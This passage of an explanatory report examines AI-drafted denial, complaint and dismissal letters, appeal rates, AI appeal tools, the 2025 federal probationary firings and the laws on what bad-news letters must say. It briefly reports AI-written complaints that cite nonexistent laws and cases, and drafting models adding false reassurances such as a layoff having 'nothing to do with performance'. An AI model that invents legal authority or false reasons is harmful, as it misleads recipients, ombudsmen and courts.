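The appeal rate is much higher in surveys of people. The Commonwealth Fund (2026), a health research foundation, reports in a news release that about half of those in its 2025 survey who experienced a denial appealed. The survey covered nearly 4,600 privately insured adults, according to the American Hospital Association's *Survey finds 1 in 5 privately insured adults reported coverage denials*. Among those who appealed a prior authorisation denial, 30 per cent got the recommended care covered and another 25 per cent got an alternative covered. A third of those who challenged a claim denial had their bills reduced or eliminated.

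The two kinds of figure can both be right, because the survey counts people and the insurers count claims. If a patient appeals one of twelve denied claims, the survey counts her as someone who appealed, while the insurers' data show one appeal for twelve denials. Patients are also more likely to remember a refused operation than a refused blood test, and many denied claims may never affect them. A quarter of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information. If a doctor's office files a new claim and the insurer pays it, the original still counts as a denial. The 0.3 per cent figure therefore greatly understates how often people contest the denials that matter to them.

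A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that a doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the cases nobody appealed would probably succeed less often, but some would still succeed. Medicare Advantage insurers issued about 3.6 million denials in 2024 that nobody appealed. If one in ten would have been reversed on appeal, which is a guess, that is about 360,000 requests.

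In 2025, the largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in HealthCare.gov plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The Medicare Advantage figure is lower than the 80.7 per cent for 2024, but this does not show a decline, because the 2025 data leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers. The differences between programmes may be partly due to how they handle appeals. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to review the appeal carefully.

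Appeal rates also differ widely between Medicare Advantage insurers. In 2024, people appealed 1.6 per cent of denials by Kaiser Foundation Health Plan and 19.9 per cent of those by CVS Health. Letters could explain part of this difference, but so could the treatments involved, the patients' health and how readily doctors appeal for them. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with its own medical group, so it might settle disagreements before anyone files an appeal. Insurers do not report their letters alongside these figures, so nobody can use the figures to isolate the effect of wording.

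### Why people do not appeal

Many people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40 per cent of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51 per cent were unsure, and 9 per cent thought they had no such right. People with marketplace plans were less likely to know about this right (34 per cent) than people with Medicare (58 per cent).

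An earlier Commonwealth Fund survey, which TechTarget reports, asked people why they had not challenged a denial. Forty-five per cent did not know their appeal rights, 40 per cent were not sure whom to contact, and 23 per cent did not have the time. In the 2025 survey, people also often doubted that an appeal would make a difference.

A letter should answer the two most common of these reasons by stating the right to appeal and giving an address. Either many letters leave this information out or people miss it, and the surveys don't show which. Adding a paragraph about appeals would help if the information is missing, but if it is already there, for example on page four after a list of definitions, the insurer would have to move it.

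However a denial letter is worded, it can't give someone the time to appeal or the nerve to leave a bill unpaid. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, some patients who appealed said that their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the bill to debt collectors while they waited for the insurer's answer, and they feared for their credit scores. One focus group participant paid for a test, saying, "I didn't want to; I was afraid". That person saw the harm and resented it, but didn't contest it.

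People who put off an appeal can miss the deadline. Ms Hale's insurer accepts requests for review only until 30 June, so if she puts her letter in a drawer and learns in July that a neighbour won a similar appeal, she is too late. A soothing letter might make this kind of delay more likely, even if she would eventually have appealed.

Help that arrives late in the process may also reach the wrong people. Felstiner and colleagues warn that reforms such as small claims courts mainly benefit people who have already turned an injury into a dispute, and that inequality may have determined much earlier who those people are. AI tools that write appeals could have the same limitation, because people have to suspect a mistake before they use the tool.

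### What a small fall in appeals would do

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials a year, one per cent of recipients appeal, and half of the appeals succeed. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and both rates are well above those for HealthCare.gov plans. Now suppose the insurer adopts more polished letters and the appeal rate falls to 0.8 per cent, while half of the appeals still succeed.

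| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 1,000 | 800 |
| Denials overturned | 500 | 400 |

If each overturned denial was an error, the insurer now leaves 100 more errors uncorrected every year. None of the people affected could notice this, because each has only one reasonable-looking letter and cannot know that she would have appealed if the insurer had worded it differently. She might say in a survey that the letter was clear and considerate.

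The insurer could notice the fall in appeals, because chance alone would normally move a total of 1,000 by only a few dozen from year to year. But its managers might well conclude that the new letters explain decisions better. To find out whether they were right, they would have to check a sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

The estimate of 100 lost corrections assumes that the 200 missing appeals were as strong as the rest. If the letters mainly discouraged people with weak cases, and only one in ten of the missing appeals would have succeeded, the loss is 20 corrections, and the letters would also have spared 180 people a pointless effort. If the letters discouraged people with strong cases more than those with weak ones, the success rate of the remaining appeals would fall, so a falling rate would be a warning sign.

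On HealthCare.gov, a one-fifth fall in appeals would mean about 53,000 fewer a year. At the 2024 success rate of about a third, insurers would leave in place roughly 18,000 denials they would otherwise have overturned. That would matter to those patients, but it would be a small number compared with the 85 million in-network denials. When only one recipient in a hundred appeals, wording can lower the appeal rate by at most one percentage point, but it could raise it by much more. In the invented example, a letter that persuaded another 1 per cent of recipients to appeal, with the same success rate, would lead to 500 more corrected errors. The total benefit from letters that encourage appeals may therefore be larger than the total harm from letters that discourage them.

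### Clearer letters and suspicious readers

AI drafting might do some of that good. In earlier KFF research, a quarter of insured adults had difficulty understanding terms their insurers used. Someone who doesn't know what "prior authorisation" means may not realise her doctor could fix the problem by sending one form. If a model removed the jargon, as Allstate's executives say theirs does, and put the right to appeal near the top, more people might notice a mistake and know what to do next. None of the studies or surveys above measured whether jargon-free letters lead to more appeals, so this benefit, like the harm, is unproven.

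The letters may also stop soothing recipients who suspect a machine wrote them, much as participants in Khadpe and colleagues' study gave senders less credit for apologies labelled as AI-assisted. A worker who decides that her employer could not be bothered to write to her may feel badly treated, and Lind and colleagues' findings suggest that this would make her more likely to sue.

Suspicion that a machine wrote a letter could instead discourage the recipient from asking for a review. People already fail to appeal because they doubt it will make a difference. A policyholder who believes a machine wrote her denial may expect a machine to read any appeal, and so decide not to file one.

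## Can recipients turn AI and uniform letters to their advantage?

Recipients can use language models too, and the best available study suggests that AI makes a complaint more likely to succeed. Uniform letters can also help them. In 2025, American federal workers used identical dismissal letters to help show that the stated reason was false. Both advantages could fade. Ombudsmen report that long AI-written complaints slow their work, and an institution that has a model reword each letter could hide that it gave everyone the same reason.

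### AI-assisted complaints about financial firms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, forwards people's complaints to financial firms and records how the firms respond. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 of these complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They ran each one through AI-detection software and counted it as AI-assisted only if the software gave a probability of at least 99 per cent. By this test, the AI-assisted share rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8 per cent in March 2024.

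After the release, firms offered relief, such as a refund or a correction, for 49.3 per cent of the complaints that were probably AI-assisted and 39.9 per cent of those that people probably wrote without AI. But people who use AI may differ from those who don't, for instance in how strong their cases are.

Shin and colleagues therefore looked for something that makes people more likely to use AI but has no other effect on how a firm treats their complaints. They chose two measures of each complainant's zip code, the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use, and a complaint handler has little reason to look up either. With this method, called instrumental variables, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

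The estimate depends on the assumption that these facts affect relief only through AI use. As a check, the researchers examined 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT's release and found no significant link between either fact and relief. This makes a long-standing difference between neighbourhoods unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one that began after the release. AI may also have led people with different kinds of cases to complain when they otherwise would not have.

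The researchers controlled for each complaint's content with a numerical summary of its meaning, which might miss details such as the date of a disputed payment. If AI prompted people to add such details, some of the benefit came from better information rather than better style.

To isolate the effect of style, Shin and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,010 participants. Participants imagined handling complaints and rated how likely they were to offer compensation, from 1 to 7. Each rated several complaints drawn at random from a mix of real ones and versions that ChatGPT had edited without changing the facts. Editing raised the ratings by about 0.3 points in the first two experiments and by 0.17 in the third, where the edited and original versions were equally long. For comparison, in a pilot study, complaints that had actually won money scored about half a point higher than those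 that had not.

AI assistance probably helped these complainants, at least while few people used it. The study does not cover replies to AI-drafted denials, and firms were probably not screening complaints for AI at the time. The style effect can also be unfair, because a person who writes a truthful complaint badly may get less than someone who presents the same facts with a chatbot's help. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators audit whether firms treat complaints with similar facts consistently.

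### Tools that write insurance appeals

Several services now draft appeals for American patients whose health insurers have refused to pay. The patient supplies her documents, and the software writes an appeal for her to submit. The law professor Jennifer Oliva, interviewed in Rogin, Mufson and Immell's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, puts the usual fee at $40 or $50. A nonprofit, Counterforce Health, charges nothing, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

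Claimable, one of the companies, combines the patient's story with clinical studies, laws and the health plan's policies. PYMNTS reports that Claimable's developers restricted the software to a curated collection of sources to stop it from inventing evidence. In a press release, Claimable (2026) claims success rates above 80 per cent for "established conditions". PYMNTS gives a figure of about three in four, which also comes from the company.

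Even if these figures are accurate, they do not show that the software improves anyone's chances. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed a similar share of all appealed denials in 2024. In a 2022 survey by the health policy researcher Miranda Yaver, 52 per cent of people who appealed won, according to IBTimes UK's *Health Insurance Denied Your Claim?*. Claimable covers only about 90 treatments and may have chosen ones for which appeals tend to succeed. A fair test would offer the tool to some patients at random and compare their results with the other patients'.

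The tools may do more good by increasing the number of appeals. Claimable reports that more than 70 per cent of patients referred to it submit an appeal, mostly on the same day, compared with about half in the Commonwealth Fund's survey. But patients whose pharmacy or clinic refers them to an appeal service have already heard that the denial is worth fighting, and many patients never hear that.

Independent researchers have graded AI-written letters to insurers on quality, but not on whether insurers approved the requests. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, had three models write 135 letters requesting approval for treatment, based on 45 invented cases. The models' average scores for clinical accuracy and argument ranged from 11.69 to 11.98 out of 12, and the researchers detected no invented clinical facts. However, the letters often lacked billing codes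 or did not say how long the approval should last, and an insurer might reject a request for either reason. Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026), in *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, also graded ChatGPT-5's letters for correctness and clinical reasoning.

*Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) says that some reviewers of health insurance appeals give letters little consideration. If so, the effect of writing style that Shin and colleagues found in financial complaints may be weaker in medical appeals, where the patient's records could decide the case.

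AI can also help a recipient demand information that a denial letter left out. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* describes an 11-page appeal that Donald Grant, a patient with a damaged spinal cord, wrote with Claimable's help. He asked UnitedHealthcare to name the doctor who would review his case and to keep that doctor separate from whoever issued the denial. He also requested his complete claim file and told the company to preserve its internal records. Few patients would know to ask for all this. One appeal can't show how often insurers comply, and the newsletter's author campaigns against insurers' practices.

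Oliva welcomes these tools but fears an "AI arms race" that patients will lose because insurers have more resources. She worries that insurers could use past claims data to predict which patients won't appeal, then deny those patients' claims. She presents this as a worst case, not a known practice. If insurers did this, appeal tools would not help, because insurers would be targeting people who don't use them.

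### Longer complaints and slower answers

The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, told a review by the UK's financial regulator that AI can help people who struggle with English or find it hard to express themselves in writing, and that clear complaints are quicker to resolve. But it also said that some AI-written complaints are far too long or incoherent, and some cite laws and past decisions that don't exist.

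The ombudsman estimates from a small sample that AI contributed to up to 35 per cent of people's replies to its initial assessments. It has also seen professional representatives, who can take up to 30 per cent of any award, answer a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing multiple errors. At two minutes a page, a caseworker would need nearly seven hours to read one of these replies, and longer to check the law in it, while other people's cases wait.

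According to the ombudsman, heavy AI use has also made some people more entrenched and more likely to insist on a final decision. This makes more work for the ombudsman, but it may help some complainants. Someone might now get a wrong initial assessment corrected when she would once have accepted it because she couldn't think how to answer it. The ombudsman calls some of these escalations "disproportionate" but does not report how often they succeed, so we can't tell from its evidence how many were warranted.

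Complaint bodies in other countries have similar concerns. In EWN's *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa*, the head of the country's National Financial Ombud Scheme says the most effective complaints are often the simplest, with a clear account of what happened and supporting documents. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, by the law firm CMS, describes staff in schools, healthcare and public bodies spending disproportionate time on AI-assisted complaints.

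These reports show that AI makes some complaints slower to handle, but they don't show that it has caused a large increase in complaints. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 per cent in a year, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*. In the UK, complaints to the Financial Ombudsman fell from 68,400 in the last quarter of 2024 to 47,300 in the last quarter of 2025. FStech's *Complaints to Financial Ombudsman fall to lowest level in two years* attributes the fall to a pause in car finance complaints and new charges for professional representatives. Changes like these could hide any effect of AI on the totals.

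So far, the UK ombudsman has responded by giving its case handlers new instructions, appointing staff to lead on AI, and warning consumers that inaccurate or irrelevant material may delay their cases. It also says it prefers to hear about an experience in the consumer's "authentic voice".

This advice is compatible with Shin and colleagues' results. Their experiments tested short complaints that ChatGPT had made clearer without changing the facts, whereas ombudsmen object mainly to padding and invented law. Asking a chatbot to tidy her account of when the leak began would probably help the complaint of Ms Hale, the policyholder in the fictional water-damage case, but asking it for every legal argument against her insurer may bury the one fact that matters.

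### Who uses AI to complain

Shin and colleagues found that early AI use in complaints was highest in zip codes where more residents spoke a language other than English at home. They also estimated that the people who chose AI would have been less likely than similar complainants to get relief without it. The complaints data suggest that educated people were not the first to benefit from the new tool, and Shin and colleagues describe the technology as an "equalizer".

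Liang and colleagues examined 687,241 complaints from the same database, up to August 2024. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that, in these complaints, AI had written or substantially changed an estimated 19.9 per cent of text from areas where fewer adults had degrees and 17.4 per cent from other areas. But these figures are for areas, so the AI users in a less educated area could still be its most educated residents.

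Both analyses also leave out everyone who never complained. Shin and colleagues found less AI use where fewer households had internet access. TechTarget's *Which AI chatbots do patients turn to for medical advice?* reports that 35 per cent of 1,250 American adults surveyed said they would never use AI for information about their health or health insurance. Specialised tools reach even fewer people. Claimable sells its newest service to drug manufacturers and health systems, among others, and drug manufacturers gain when an insurer pays for an expensive drug. A patient whose insurer won't cover four physiotherapy sessions is less likely to find a company eager to help her.

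### The probationary firings

In February 2025, US federal agencies fired more than 24,000 probationary employees in three weeks. These employees were still in a trial period and had fewer appeal rights than permanent staff. The most detailed account is in Judge William Alsup's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The agencies used form letters for the dismissals, and Alsup did not find that AI had written any of them.

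The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets personnel policy for the federal government but has no power to fire other agencies' staff. On 20 January, it told agencies to list their probationary employees and pointed out that agencies could dismiss them without triggering a right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' cases. On 12 February, it gave agencies until the end of the next day to act on those they wished to dismiss, and attached a template letter.

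According to Alsup's March memorandum in *American Federation of Government Employees v. United States Office of Personnel Management* (FindLaw), the template was mostly generic, with gaps for each agency to fill in, but it included a specific reason: the agency had found, "based on your performance", that the employee had not shown that keeping her would be in the public interest.

The Department of Agriculture, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Science Foundation (NSF) used this wording. The Department of Health and Human Services instead told its workers that they were not "fit for continued employment" because their skills did not match its needs. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) used similar language.

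| Employee | Agency | Latest performance review | Reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leandra Bailey | Forest Service | Highest mark in every category | Performance |
| Andrew Frassetto | NSF | "Outstanding program director", five days earlier | Performance |
| Alexandra Avila | NOAA | "A resounding success", nine days earlier | Fitness |

Traci DiMartini, the head of personnel at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), swore that nobody had considered performance before issuing the notices. She said evaluating 6,700 people would have taken weeks or months. She had already told staff, "I cannot explain to you why this has happened." NSF officials told the workers they were firing that the agency had chosen to keep all of them, but that OPM had ordered otherwise late on a Friday night. They said the reason in the letters was "boilerplate we received from OPM".

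Unions and other organisations sued. The government replied that OPM had only made suggestions and that the agencies had decided for themselves. In March, Alsup ordered six agencies to offer people their jobs back, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold on 8 April. Ten days later, Alsup issued the second order, finding that OPM had directed the firings and that performance, the stated reason for them, was "a total sham". In his view, OPM had used that reason to avoid the rules for large layoffs, which give some protection to military veterans.

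Alsup did not order reinstatement again, because agencies had since rehired many of the workers and were free to make their own decisions. But he found that the false reason would keep harming people, since each would have to tell future employers that she had lost a job over her performance. His preliminary order barred the agencies from using the template, "including any altered or modified versions". It also gave them until 8 May to send every recipient an individually addressed written statement that her dismissal was not about performance or fitness but part of a government-wide mass termination. If an agency had actually evaluated someone, it could instead give the court a sworn explanation.

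### How identical letters helped

A worker fired for poor performance would normally have to defend her own work. Bailey could have produced her reviews, and the Forest Service could have replied that her manager had changed his mind. That reply became hard to believe once workers at different agencies compared letters, because managers across the government were unlikely to have assessed thousands of people separately and reached the same conclusion, in the same words, within days.

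The common source was still visible despite small changes. The Department of Health and Human Services replaced "performance" with "fitness", but Alsup noted in his April order that its letters otherwise followed the template "down to the footnotes".

Matching text hurt the government again in court. The government submitted sworn declarations from six agencies. Two agencies stated in identical terms that they had reviewed every probationary employee's performance. The other four submitted very similar declarations but left that statement out. Alsup could easily see the omission because so much of the rest matched, and he found the declarations unconvincing.

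The shared template also let one order cover thousands of people. Alsup could identify the affected workers by the letter they had received, presume that the reason it gave was false, and leave each agency to prove any exceptions. He did not have to decide whether each worker had done her job well. In the humanities grants case, the nearly identical notices helped recipients see that they were not alone.

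The wording was only part of the plaintiffs' evidence. They also had OPM's emails, recordings of meetings and testimony to Congress, and some Department of Energy letters included the words "Per OPM instructions". Identical text alone proves only that letters have a common source. If an insurer checks 500 water-damage claims and finds a slow leak behind each one, it can honestly put the same paragraph in all 500 letters. OPM's wording was damaging because it was presented as a judgement about one person's work.

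### What a model could hide

Suppose OPM had asked agencies to have a language model write each worker a different letter based on their job description. Bailey's letter might have cited "limited progress in managing field data" and Frassetto's "insufficient attention to portfolio priorities". Both would have known the criticism was unfair, but each might have blamed a manager's misjudgment. Neither would have had much cause to suspect that OPM had chosen the same reason for everyone.

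Using a model to reword each letter could therefore hide a common reason that a template would reveal. This is an inference from a case about form letters, not a finding about AI-drafted ones. Rewording would also make a single court order harder to obtain, because an agency could argue that every letter gave its own reason and needed its own hearing. A judge could still group the workers by dismissal date or by the instruction behind their letters, but someone would first have to discover that instruction.

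Rewording would not hide everything. Researchers can look for AI-written text in bulk, as Shin and colleagues did with detection software, though knowing that a model wrote two letters does not show whether both came from one decision. Invented details are also easier to disprove than a vague reference to performance. If Bailey had never managed field data, her letter would have been plainly wrong. If the plaintiffs obtained an instruction such as "give a performance reason for each person on this list", it would be stronger evidence than any template.

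Recipients would have to collect many differently worded letters to spot a common reason behind them. The federal workers had unions whose staff spent thousands of hours answering members' calls and emails about the firings. Ms Hale doesn't know who else had claims refused by her insurer that month, so she couldn't gather their letters, even if a chatbot could sort them by reason in a few minutes.

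## What must a bad-news letter say by law?

The information that the law requires in a bad-news message depends mainly on the kind of decision behind it, and hardly ever on whether a person or a model wrote it. In the United States, a health plan that refuses a claim has to give its reasons and explain how to appeal, but an employer that turns down a job applicant can usually send one vague sentence or nothing.

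The table compares what institutions must tell recipients, roughly from the strictest duties to the loosest.

| Message | Specific reasons | Route of appeal | Named person | Disclosure of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit denial by a US employer's plan | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Suspension or dismissal of an EU platform worker | Yes | Yes, review by the platform | Yes, a contact person | Yes, of automated decisions |
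| US credit refusal | Yes, at once or on request | No | A person or office, if reasons come only on request | No |
| California firing based primarily on AI, from July 2027 | No, but a description of the data on request | No | Yes, a human contact | Yes, of AI's part in the decision |
| US mass layoff | Usually no | No | Yes, a company official | Only in California, from 2027, if automation replaced the jobs |
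| US job rejection | Usually no | No | No | Usually no |

### Benefit denials

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers the health, disability and other benefits that most private American employers provide. When a plan denies a claim, section 503 of the Act requires it to give specific reasons "written in a manner calculated to be understood by the participant". The Department of Labor first issued detailed rules under that section in 1977 and revised them in 2000.

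The current text, in eCFR's *Claims procedure*, requires a denial notice to include:

- the specific reasons for the denial
- the plan provisions behind it
- any further information the claimant needs to supply, and why
- the review procedure, its time limits and the right to sue if the review fails

Ms Hale's home insurance falls under state law instead. But if her employer's health plan had used the "Dear Policyholder" letter from the water-damage example to refuse payment for treatment, it would have broken the rules, because the letter includes nothing on the list.

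Health plans have extra duties, but they can meet some of them by offering information instead of including it in the letter. A plan that relied on an internal guideline must either provide it or tell the patient that she can have a free copy. If the plan decided that a treatment was not medically necessary, it must either explain the clinical judgement behind that decision or offer to explain it free of charge. A patient who doesn't take up the offer may never learn why the plan decided the treatment wasn't necessary for her.

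The rules for disability benefits are stricter. The notice has to explain why the plan disagreed with the claimant's own doctors, with experts the plan consulted, or with a Social Security decision that she is disabled. A model could not write this explanation properly from a one-line instruction, because it would need each expert's conclusions and the plan's reasons for rejecting them.

Patients have at least 180 days to appeal a health plan's denial. The reviewer must look at the claim afresh and can't be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate. If the denial rested on a medical judgement, the reviewer must also consult a suitably trained health professional who had no part in the first decision. But the denial notice doesn't have to name the person who made that decision, so a patient can't tell from the letter whether the reviewer is independent of that person.

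Claimants can also ask for free copies of all documents relevant to their claims. The rules count a document as relevant if the plan generated it while making the decision, even if the plan did not rely on it. A claimant could argue that this covers the instructions and drafts behind an AI-written denial. The plan could reply that it had decided before the model wrote anything. The claimant's argument would be stronger if the model had supplied the reason as well as the wording. The rules do not mention AI drafts, so a court would have to settle the point.

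If a plan fails to follow these procedures, the claimant can generally sue without finishing the plan's own appeals, which helps people who can afford a lawsuit. The rules also require safeguards to ensure that plans treat similar claimants consistently where appropriate, so when two patients get the same reason for a denial, it may be evidence that the plan followed the law.

### Denials that need a clinician

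Some states also regulate who can deny coverage for medical care. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from leaving it to AI to deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. Arizona similarly requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually.

When the insurer writes to the patient's doctor, California's rules also require it to give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the refusal. The patient must get a clear explanation of the reasons, but the rules require the name and number only in the doctor's letter. A patient who wants to question the person who refused her treatment may therefore need her doctor to call.

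These laws do not stop a model from writing the letter after a clinician has made the decision. They also generally do not apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself instead of buying insurance, because ERISA limits the states' power over those plans.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform to give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

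The platform must also provide a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons with the worker. The contact person must have the training and authority to do this, but the Directive does not require them to have the power to reverse the decision. A worker who is still dissatisfied can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply. A courier who loses his account will therefore have a clearer right to an explanation than most American employees who lose their jobs.

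Outside platform work, European protection depends more on how the institution made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person affected normally has the right to give her view, contest the outcome and have a human intervene. She is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 does not apply if a claims manager makes the decision and a model only writes the letter.

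Adding a brief human step may not stop a decision from counting as automated. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. Extending that ruling to a letter would require showing that the model's text had influenced the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask an institution to explain a decision that seriously affects them if it was based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, dismissal, credit scoring and public benefits. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not extend to a model used only to word a letter, and it has little practical effect until the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply.

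### Credit refusals

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses a consumer's completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days. The lender must state its principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't merely cite its internal standards or say that she missed the qualifying score.

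Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for denying credit, with no exception for complicated models. Because this duty is in the regulation itself, it binds lenders even if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues or withdraws guidance on AI.

The duty creates a problem for AI drafting because a reason can be specific and still be wrong. Suppose a lender's scoring system rejects an applicant mainly because her credit history is short. A second model drafts the letter using only her application, which shows large debts, and writes that her "existing obligations are too high". The applicant might spend a year paying off those debts, apply again and be refused for the same undisclosed reason. To comply, the lender has to give the drafting model the scoring system's actual reasons and check that they appear in the letter.

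Regulation B does not give the applicant a right to appeal. She can apply again, sue the lender, or complain to the federal agency whose name and address the notice must include.

### Firings and California's new law

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss people without giving a reason, unless a contract or union agreement requires one. Missouri has an old exception that is unusually relevant to AI drafting. A manager at a company with at least seven workers must sign a letter truthfully stating why an employee was dismissed, if the employee worked there for at least 90 days and makes a proper written request.

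Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result with other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews, or with the data behind the result. If that person can't corroborate the result, the employer can't use it.

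The employee must then receive a separate notice in plain language. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, confirm that a human reviewed the decision, and provide a human contact. It must also state that the employer cannot retaliate against her for using her rights. On request, she can get a description of her data that the system used.

Suppose a warehouse uses software that scores each packer's speed and recommends dismissing the slowest. Under the new law, a manager would have to look beyond the recommendation, and might discover that one packer was slow because she was training two new colleagues. If the manager dismissed her anyway, the notice would disclose the software's part in the decision but would not have to explain why the manager thought the dismissal was justified.

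An employer can avoid the notice if it did not rely "primarily" on the software, and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the law does not define that term. In some cases, however, the employer will have to prove that it did not rely primarily on the software, or that it followed the rules. This matters because a dismissed worker is unlikely to know how much weight her manager gave to a score.

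The law probably does not cover a tool that only drafts the dismissal letter. It defines an automated decision system as one that "issues simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" to assist or replace human judgement. A letter is not obviously simplified output, and a model that writes it after the decision does not help anyone decide. But if a manager asks the same model whom to dismiss, its answer is a recommendation, and the law could apply.

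Some managers told ResumeTemplates.com that they let AI make layoff decisions without human review. This will be illegal in California from July 2027 if courts count layoffs as "termination decisions", a term the law doesn't define. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which may not worry a large employer unless it has many violations or also faces a lawsuit.

Newsom had vetoed a broader version in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The earlier bill would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Job applicants therefore lost the most when the bill was narrowed.

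### Layoff notices

The federal WARN Act generally requires larger American employers to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff or plant closing. The notice to each worker has to include the expected date, whether the layoff is permanent, and the name and telephone number of a company official. The employer does not normally have to explain in the notice why it is cutting jobs or why it chose that worker.

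California's version applies to establishments with at least 75 employees, and the California Assembly's *SB 951* describes a mass layoff under it as one that affects 50 or more people within 30 days. From January 2027, if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoff, the notice must begin, "This notice is for a technology displacement." It must also identify the technology and the work it will take over. An employer must therefore disclose that it is replacing its claims staff with a model, but not that a model wrote the notices when it closes an office for other reasons.

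Employers that say more than the law requires can create evidence against themselves. In *Don't Use AI Alone to Break Layoff News* (2026), published by SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, the employment lawyer Mary Kathryn King warns that a model may soften the news by adding that a layoff "has nothing to do with performance". If performance was part of the reason, that statement is false, and King says inconsistent messages can weaken the employer's position in court.

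Suppose a company dismisses a 58-year-old engineer and he sues for age discrimination. The company replies that it chose him because his last two projects failed. His lawyer then produces the dismissal notice, in which the company assured him that his work was not the issue. The company now has to explain why its reason changed, and a jury may conclude that the new one is an excuse. Commentary on Mondaq, a legal website, similarly warns that employees may use an incorrect notice as proof that the company had no good reason to lay them off.

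Neither article cites a case of this happening with an AI-drafted notice. A kind manager writing without AI may tell the same white lie, but a drafting tool could put it in hundreds of notices. The probationary firings show how much trouble a false reason can cause at that scale.

Bradford Newman, another lawyer quoted in the SHRM article, wants a human to check every AI-drafted notice for this kind of mistake. An employer could also reduce the danger by leaving out all explanations, which American law often allows, so good legal advice may lead to the vague letters that critics dislike. An employee would be better served if the company checked the real reason and stated it, but the company may see only the legal risk.

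### Job rejections

Rejected job applicants usually have the weakest rights. Private American employers generally don't have to tell them why they were rejected, identify who made the decision or offer an appeal. An employer that rejects someone because of a background report must name the company that supplied it and explain how to dispute errors, but it does not have to explain how it weighed the report's contents.

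The law usually doesn't require employers to explain why they rejected an applicant, so there is usually no required explanation for AI drafting to remove. Some places do require employers to disclose automated screening. New York City requires notice before an employer uses certain automated tools to assess candidates, but this doesn't cover a model that only writes the rejection. Applicants can sue over discrimination, but a letter that thanks them for their interest and mentions "a strong field of candidates" offers little evidence either way.

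### Mass-produced reasons in Canadian courts

A legal duty to give reasons is only useful if courts check whether those reasons fit the case. Canada's Federal Court has repeatedly done this with immigration refusals that contain boilerplate. Officers prepare many of these refusals with Chinook, an Excel-based tool that the immigration department introduced in 2018. The tool arranges applicants' information in columns and offers ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt.

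The department maintains that Chinook does not use AI and does not make or recommend decisions, according to *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026). The cases therefore concern form letters with software support. Chinook displays a message telling officers to write an individual note if the ready-made one does not reflect their reasons, according to an affidavit cited by the law blog Meurrens on Immigration.

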